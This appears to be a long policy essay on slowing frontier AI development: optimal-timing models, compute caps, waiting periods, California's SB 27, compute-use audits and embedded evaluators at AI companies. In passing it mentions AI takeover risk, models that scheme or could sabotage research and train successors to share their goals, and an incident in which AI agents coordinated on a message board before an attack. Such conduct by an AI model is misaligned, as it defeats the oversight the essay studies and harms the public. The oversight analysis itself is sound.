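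A fixed date is also worse than a decision that responds to evidence. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the scenario with five years to go, and assumes the initial risk is unknown, the average pause rises from 1.3 to 3.2 years and the risk at launch falls from 20 to 17 percent. In some other scenarios the tests shorten the pause, because good results let developers launch sooner. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

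### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Vague rules could produce paperwork that slows useful products without making dangerous ones safer. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where fewer outsiders would see it. Enforcing a pause could also require a powerful control apparatus.

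He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. The people who decide will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so waiting a few more decades may suit them. After that, a new group of fairly healthy people may make the same choice.

For these reasons, Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses that come out best in his model. He gives no probabilities for these failures, so his list is more useful as a guide to designing a pause than as evidence that pausing is a mistake.

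### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper counts only people now alive and reduces what they want to the length and quality of their own lives. Many people also want humanity to continue. He suspects that an ordinary person, offered a life of 1,000 years, would not accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. His guess seems at least as plausible as the preferences in Bostrom's model.

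He also complains that an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk is sometimes the best choice in the model. This happens only in the version without discounting and if safety research achieves nothing.

His objection about consent is harder to answer. A patient chooses whether to have surgery, but a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not discuss this. In the paper's online discussion, Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that working out the consequences of a choice does not settle who should make it. That is true, but it means the calculation cannot justify a launch by itself.

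The sum also leaves out how deaths are distributed across the population. Bostrom says that the risk could represent the expected fraction of people who die, rather than the chance that everyone does. On that reading, killing 97 percent of humanity for certain to give the rest 1,400 years each would count as a slight improvement on the present. Hardly anyone would accept that, so even someone with a person-affecting view has to consider more than the average outcome per person.

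In the same discussion, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He treats it as one part of a "moral parliament", which gives some weight to each of several ethical theories. He agreed that people care about their children, but pointed out that they also care about their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never write.

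Bostrom also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic's argument is stronger, because someone can give future generations a small weight and still find extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

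### If future generations count

Bostrom made the classic case for patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Suppose humanity could have a billion good years. A year's delay would lose a billionth of that future, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of it, as much as ten million years of delay would lose.

This does not mean that humanity should wait for millions of years, because other disasters could destroy it in the meantime. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, weighs the two dangers against each other. Suppose that only humanity's survival matters, that other causes carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, and that a successful launch ends those dangers. It is then best to launch when the risk from AI has fallen to 0.001/(0.001 + r). If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, that is 0.94 percent, and the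 best waits are:

| Risk today | If only the lifespans of people now alive count | If only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | None | 16 years |
| 20 percent | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50 percent | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 80 percent | 13.8 years | 42 years |

The 0.1 percent figure is only an illustration, and research may not keep reducing the risk at the assumed rate for decades. If research removed only 2 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best wait from a starting risk of 50 percent would be about 117 years.

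Few governments would ask their citizens to give up so much for people who do not yet exist. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democracies cannot base policy on longtermist reasoning, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes. Häggström faults Bostrom's new paper for leaving out future people, but in 2016 he wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking literally Bostrom's earlier claims about the value of future people.

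### Growth against extinction

Economists have asked how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford University models a society that chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but could kill everyone in any given year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

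A simplified version shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Society should stop using AI when that ratio reaches ten, because the expected loss from extinction then equals the gain from growth. If doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, that happens after 40 years, at a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, it happens after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent.

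Most people would therefore have little reason to risk their lives just to become richer. Longer lives are a much stronger reason, and Jones found that society can accept far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include economic growth without AI and pauses for safety work, and found that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks.

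In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast industries should adopt a technology that may prove harmful after they depend on it. They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up as society learns about the danger. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Their model covers adoption, not development, but it gives a reason to doubt that a bigger benefit always justifies moving faster.

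Governments can also reduce AI risk by spending money on safety instead of delaying development. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile even without counting the benefits to future generations.

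That spending could also reduce what people lose by waiting. In Bostrom's basic model with an initial risk of 50 percent, raising the yearly rate of safety progress from 10 to 50 percent cuts the optimal wait from 9.4 years to 3.9 and the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 3 percent. People who want the benefits soon and people who want to avoid extinction both have reason to fund safety research, provided that money can speed it up.

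### The assumptions that matter most

If safety research achieves nothing, delay leads to more deaths without any benefit, whether or not future people count. If it does reduce the risk, the best length of delay depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add beyond what medicine could achieve without it. With a remaining life expectancy of 60 years after launch instead of 1,400, the best delay in the 50 percent example doubles to about 19 years.

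The choice between present and future people matters most when the risk is low. At 5 percent, it makes the difference between launching at once and waiting 16 years. At higher risks, some delay is better from both perspectives. Someone who puts the initial risk at 50 percent and cares only about people now alive should want a pause of at least 11 months before launch in seven of Bostrom's eight main scenarios.

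## Ways to slow frontier development

People who decide that some delay is worth its drawbacks still need a way to bring it about. A worried company could slow down by itself. Anthropic has begun to do this on a small scale, but competition limits how far any company is likely to go without the others.

### Why one company will not slow far alone

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends the takeoff model to three rival companies. Each chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research. The prize is commercial leadership, and a company improves its chance of winning it by finishing takeoff earlier. The companies also share a hazard, because a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have built.

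A company that speeds up keeps all the benefit of arriving earlier but bears only a third of the danger it adds. Gan shows that it will therefore accept another month of delay only if that month reduces cumulative hazard by at least

N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's eventual value, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, π at one half and κ at 0.075, which means a year's lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. The threshold is then 8.3 percent a month.

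If a common rule binds all three companies, none can gain on the others, one of them wins the prize at any speed, and together they bear all of the danger. They should then accept any month of delay that cuts the hazard by more than r, or 0.25 percent.

| Situation in Gan's model | Share of compute in capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
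| One company almost stops | 0.06 percent; rivals 35 percent | 20 months for the rivals | 57 percent |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |
| Common rule, no deadline | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

According to Gan's formula for arrival dates, a company that almost stops its research delays its rivals by only about two months. The risk falls to 57 percent mostly because each company accounts for a third of it in the model. If the rivals did not slow down at all, the risk would still fall to about 61 percent.

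These numbers do not measure how strongly competition drives real companies. Gan chose κ so that racing companies would put half their compute into research, so the speed of the race is an input to the model. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces that split. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the threshold for a racing company drops to 1.7 percent a month, still about seven times the threshold under a common rule. The model also includes only commercial stakes, so executives who fear for their own lives might hold back more than it predicts.

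Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. It could lead to more safety work, but the companies in the model respond to lower risk by racing harder. If each had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, they would raise their research share to 75 percent, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. The model probably exaggerates this response, because it leaves out the revenue that companies would lose during the race by taking compute away from customers.

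In this model, the companies slow to a coordinated pace only if they are bound by a common rule or if they all publish their capability research fully and immediately, since nobody can then get ahead. Real releases fall well short of that.

A company could also make its slowdown depend on what its rivals do. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), a reply to Scott Alexander, describes a pause in which one leading company stops training frontier models and moves its staff to alignment and products, then resumes if the others don't follow. Gan's model cannot represent this plan because each company in it picks one research share and keeps it. A company that pauses this way risks at most part of its lead, which makes the plan more attractive than an unconditional stop. But someone would have to judge whether rivals were really responding, and Irving doubts that companies tend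 to act on such ambiguous evidence.

### A temporary pause

A government's bluntest option is to order companies to stop improving frontier models, including those they use only internally. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could impose such an order with little setup time, for example by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. The order would delay development by about as long as it lasted, minus any time developers made up afterwards.

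A rule as simple as a full pause would also stop safety experiments, and so waste much of the time it gained. The AI Futures Project treats such a pause as a stopgap until rules that allow some training are ready.

A full pause is also hard to time well. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore argues for controls that a government can tighten or loosen as it learns more. It proposes a hard cap on total research compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a limit on the size of single training runs. The cap is meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax for harms that grow more gradually and that society needs time to adapt to.

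### A research compute cap

A research compute cap limits the share of its compute that a company may use to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, proposes a version in which capability research includes experiments on algorithms and data, training runs, and the AI agents that help with them. Work that makes models both safer and more capable also counts.

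In one example, a company puts 64 percent of its compute into capability research, 19 percent into serving customers and 4 percent into other research. If it cut capability research to 19 percent, the share for serving customers would rise to 51 percent and the share for other research to 11 percent, so the company could keep selling its products.

The cap would slow AI progress because researchers need chips to test their ideas. With less compute, they run fewer experiments and fewer agents, and their training runs are smaller or take longer. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period of rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. They think this is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

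A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Cutting research's share of compute from 64 to 15 percent reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3. If a company's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, research compute takes 12.6 months to return to its old level. In Gan's equations, that is the longest delay such a cut can cause. For a takeoff that would otherwise last 18 months, the delay is about nine months.

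A cap set at a fixed share of the chip stock delays developers only once, because the number of chips they can use grows with the stock. To continue slowing them, a government would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total number of chips.

Companies could also evade a cap by hiding compute or by labelling capability research as something else, so Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to verify how companies use their chips. An earlier AI Futures Project proposal was meant to avoid arguments about labels by requiring companies, for instance, to give at least 70 percent of their compute to customers and 25 percent to safety research whose code and results they publish. Few companies would want to do valuable capability research under the safety label if their rivals could read it.

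A cap takes compute from research, but a government that wants more safety work could take it from customers instead. Gan compares the two options in the paper on allocating compute. Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately but delays no model. Taking it from research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available when takeoff ends. If customers can use all of that later compute, taking compute from them does less harm in Gan's main example, unless a company puts more than about 64 percent of its compute into research. One frontier company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers, so for that company Gan's result favours taking the compute from research.

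### How much less compute slows research

The case for a cap depends on how much progress relies on compute rather than ideas and labour. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. Time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

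The result assumes there is no software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Takeoff might be a software-only singularity, so the paper is better evidence about the years before takeoff. The paper also studies slower growth in compute, whereas a cap on the research share is a one-off cut.

A modified version of the AI Futures Model, the simulation behind the AI Futures Project's forecasts, gives a more direct estimate. In this model, if a company's research compute falls to a tenth of its old level and stays there, takeoff is about six times slower than if compute had stayed at the old level, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

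The slowdown is smaller than the cut because a company with fewer chips can partly make up for them with better software. A simplified formula for the effect is

slowdown = c^((λ + β)/(1 + β))

Here c is the factor by which compute falls, λ is how strongly research effort responds to compute, and β is how quickly new software improvements become harder to find. The slowdown is only c^λ if improvements don't become harder to find at all, but it approaches c if they become harder to find very quickly, since better software then offers little help.

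Assuming a tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold, the 15 percent cap would make progress about three times slower at first. Research that would have taken six months would then take 18, again a delay of a year. The effect would fade as total compute grew.

The sixfold estimate and the AI Futures Project's own forecasts share a model, so the agreement between these figures is weaker support than it looks. The largest uncertainty in the sixfold estimate is how fast software is improving today. Another important input, how research responds to compute, comes from a poll of AI researchers.

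Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that restricting compute would slow AI development. METR attributed about 80 percent of the company's recent acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that when researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50 percent. One version of the argument treats software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, dividing compute by 4.3 would roughly halve the speed of software progress even if the company kept all its human and AI labour. It would also lose some AI labour, because agents run on chips too.

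### A waiting period

Under a waiting period, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. This restricts which models may do research rather than how much compute research may use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could make much longer. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding, but still allow the routine help companies have had from AI for years.

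The delay is usually much shorter than the sum of the waits, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 30 percent faster. During a 60-day wait, the company does as much work with its old model as it would have done in 46 days with the new one, so it loses 14 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses 30 days. A waiting period therefore causes a longer delay during takeoff, when each model is a bigger improvement on the last. These delays add up over successive models.

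*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the delays with the AI Futures Model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Length of wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that outdoes top experts (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
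|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The underlying forecasts are also very uncertain. Gan notes that the AI Futures Model's published forecasts for the length of takeoff have medians of 9 to 18 months but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

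Anthropic has promised to experiment with a 14-day wait. The delay would be small, but the company would learn how to run such a rule, which is partly why Lifland welcomes it. The AI Futures Project has suggested a wait of perhaps nine months, which would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals.

Even a rule that doesn't mention compute is hard to enforce without checks on how companies use their compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could run a forbidden model on chips that nobody monitors.

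In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Romeo Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) find that capping the compute used for AI R&D works about as well as requiring a waiting period before deployment, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking the internal use of new models, mainly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

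### Delaying one model

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

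*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the model's estimate is probably slightly too low.

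Both can be right, because Anthropic could lose a good part of its commercial lead in a six-week delay while its research barely slows, since its staff can go on running experiments and improving existing models. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where work on other models made up for most of the cut in Astra training, according to the company's August figures. Postponing a run does give a company time to put security in place before the model exists, which a delay after training cannot do. Anthropic has also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, according to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, and that might slow its research more than the six-week delay.

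In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Cancelling a release protects the public from that model, but it doesn't slow research unless the company also stops using the model internally.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

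Caps and waiting periods limit the inputs to research because chips and days are easier to measure than danger. A government could instead limit risk directly. Under the AI Futures Project's version, each company would submit safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risk from its systems is acceptably low. Independent assessors would review these cases and estimate the company's total risk, and the government would set the maximum allowed, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

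If this worked, it would have a large advantage over a cap, because companies could move quickly when they had good evidence of safety and would have to slow down when they did not. They would also have a reason to choose safer methods even when those methods had large drawbacks. The AI Futures Project gives the example of algorithms that are less dangerous but ten times less efficient, which a compute cap would give companies no reason to use.

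Nobody can predict how much delay a ceiling would cause, because strict assessors could stop development for years and lenient ones might not slow it at all. A monthly ceiling also allows a lot of risk to build up. At 1 percent a month, the total is 17 percent over an 18-month takeoff and 26 percent over 30 months, so a slower takeoff would need a lower ceiling to be equally safe.

The main difficulty is that assessors do not know how to measure these risks well. Estimates of 0.5 percent and 5 percent could both be defensible, and companies and officials would have strong reasons to favour whichever suited them. The AI Futures Project thinks a ceiling would be the best of its options if it were well run, but also the most vulnerable to government incompetence or malice.

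### Safety requirements or compute caps now

Amodei nevertheless puts assessed risk at the centre of his proposals for US legislation. He sets out five principles:

- Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test frontier models.
- Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
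- A waiting period limits the speed at which models can help build their successors.
- The government can block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds if safety and security have not improved to match.

Dario Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' existing liability for harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

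Lifland supports the assessments, the testing, the evaluators and the waiting period, but wants a longer wait. Lifland and Amodei disagree about what should slow companies down now. Amodei would make progress depend on safety, while Lifland would cap research compute immediately, because risk assessment is too immature to settle whether a model is safe enough. If assessors cannot tell, a safety requirement might not stop anything, but a cap would still slow research.

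Unlike Amodei's approach, a cap slows harmless progress along with dangerous progress. It could even hinder safety, because Larsen and Dean count research that improves both safety and capability towards the limit. These drawbacks matter less if nobody can yet tell harmless progress from dangerous progress.

They also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei believes that good choices can make the risks "very small" and, in his September essay, hoped for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an agreement with China because the US lead is far shorter. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", whereas Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and resume slowly, and only if negotiations with China fail. Mowshowitz also doubts that careful management and moderate caution will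 be enough.

The estimates favor Lifland's side of the argument about immediate action. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, AI that outperforms top experts would arrive about four months later, a delay well short of the year or two that Amodei himself hopes to gain. His proposed power to block models could make up the difference, but only if officials were willing to stop a leading company on contested evidence. Justifying a cap requires only an argument about chips, though that is also difficult.

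### California's SB 27

In early December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would combine a cap with a waiting period. Both would apply from April 2027 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research. From July 2027, a state agency could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety.

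The bill does not yet specify the percentage for the cap or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think it could gain "quite optimistically, a year or so". Their long list of problems with the bill is more persuasive because they support it and have advised one of its sponsoring organisations.

Their biggest concern is an exemption for models trained with 10²⁵ operations or fewer. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model below this limit can probably beat the larger, months-old models that the waiting period would allow. A company could then do its research with small new models and hardly slow down. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

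Enforcement also looks weak. Developers would have to report how they divide their compute, but independent checks of the reports would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator could not conduct its own audits, and each developer could choose how to count its operations. A start-up could also immediately use a frontier company's newest model for research, and the results might get back to that company. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of global revenue, not yet specified, whichever is higher.

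April 2027 would be very fast for legislation but may still be late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives even odds that AI will match the best human AI researchers by May 2027, and his coauthors expect this later that year. If Kokotajlo is right, the cap would have about a month to delay that milestone. The waiting period could still slow later development, provided legislators closed the exemption for smaller models.

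## What overseers can see inside AI companies and their models

Under SB 27, a cap on research compute would run for 18 months before anyone independent checked the developers' reports. Only honest companies will follow a limit that nobody can check, and even they will be tempted to cheat if they suspect their rivals of cheating, because they would expect to fall behind by complying. Any rule on speed therefore needs someone outside the company who can see enough to tell whether the company is following the rule.

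### Records of compute use

Lifland argues that almost every pacing proposal short of switching off the chips depends on verified records of how companies use their compute. Even if a law only required companies to monitor their AI agents, auditors would need to know that no agents were running on chips outside the monitoring. Delaying only the large training runs might take less checking, but researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay. Those unused methods could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities once training resumed, or rivals could steal them.

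Larsen and Dean describe how companies could produce such records. A company starts by logging every job its chips run, measured in GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). The log shows who ran the job, when, and on what type of chip. For research jobs, it also points to the code and data, and identifies the AI agent that started the job if one did. For jobs where a model answers queries, it shows which model ran, how much text it processed, and whether the company will train on the results.

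The company then converts its different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories, using both AI classifiers and people. Larsen and Dean concede that they cannot define capability research crisply. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with compute from another category. In their example, the result looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
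|---|---|
| Capability research | 64 percent |
| Serving customers | 19 percent |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2 percent |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 percent |
| Other research, including safety | 4 percent |
| Idle chips | 7 percent |

Idle chips include spares, chips that are temporarily down and new racks not yet in use. In this example, they account for more of the company's compute than safety research does.

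The company would publish these shares about every two weeks, along with its method, its estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as something other than capability research, so that outsiders could judge whether the labels were fair. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish all this in documents that carry a penalty for false statements, at first the safety framework that California requires and later financial disclosures. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures much more carefully themselves.

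Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. The auditor has to establish that the company used the compute visible to the auditor as it claims, and that it isn't using any other compute. The second task is probably harder, because a company's own records can't prove that they are complete.

Larsen and Dean do not consider the basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would put companies under strong pressure to get around it. They argue that the error would be about 6 percent even under that pressure with extra auditing measures. This figure comes from their own analysis, so it is best treated as a target.

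If the error means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent. With compute doubling every six months, a cut from 64 percent would then cause a delay of at most about 9.6 months, rather than 12.6. A cap would still be worth having at that level of accuracy, but much tighter caps would be hard to verify, because under a 5 percent cap the same error would let a company use more than twice its allowance.

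Better auditing can reduce these errors but probably can't remove them. Auditors rely on logs the company produces and on judgement about borderline research, and executives may not know everything their staff and agents are doing. Compute records also don't show how dangerous a model is or whether anyone is watching it properly, so overseers need a closer view to assess either.

### Evaluators inside the companies

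Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. An evaluator has to be inside the company to see whether monitoring covers every agent and how staff respond to an alarm.

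Companies had experimented with deeper access before the incident. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. Amodei went further in September, when he promised employee-like access. He compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

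Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work on these terms. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says it cannot publish all its safety evidence itself because some would help malicious actors or competitors.

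Altman had promised "employee-like access" too. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms differ from one assessor to another. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give the details of two of the agreements, which contrast with METR's at Anthropic:

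| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as an employee | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information; restrictions on using what staff say | Redactions of non-public information; no results about internal-only models |

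Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and has editorial control of its report. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

The restrictions on talking to staff are the most worrying part. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*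 (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

An evaluator who has to ask for each document will rarely find a problem that nobody has mentioned. An outsider free to talk to staff across OpenAI and read their messages might have recognised the agents' message board as a warning before the attack on Hugging Face, but one limited to a fixed list of documents and contacts probably would not have.

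OpenAI's programme is still better than what it replaced. METR will choose its own priorities, within limits set by OpenAI, for examining misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts). Goodfire's work looks less like oversight because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's promise.

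### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report gives some idea of what outside scrutiny can achieve. In August Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Three METR researchers published their assessment of that claim on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public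 evidence suggested.

If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough, it will rise as Anthropic makes them more capable, unless the safeguards also improve. The review therefore supports slowing down more than its headline conclusion of low risk suggests.

The reviewers did this work before the new access began and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. METR's separate assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic involved far more access but led to heavier redactions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that over 11 weeks a METR team examined internal performance data and figures on compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

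Greater access did not settle the question either. METR's main estimate was a speed-up of 1.9 times, but Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Outside readers can still catch a company describing itself too favourably. Anthropic's public risk report in August estimated that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR (2026) had found a clearer mistake in Anthropic's February report, which counted one missing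 answer in a staff survey as a negative answer.

The difference between 1.97 and two matters because two is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. The policy recognises "dramatically accelerated progress" when capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November the company stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's data that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed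 the company's early warning threshold.

If a pacing rule took effect at such a threshold, the company would have a strong incentive to favor a later date. Someone else would have to decide when the threshold had been reached, and would need to see the evidence.

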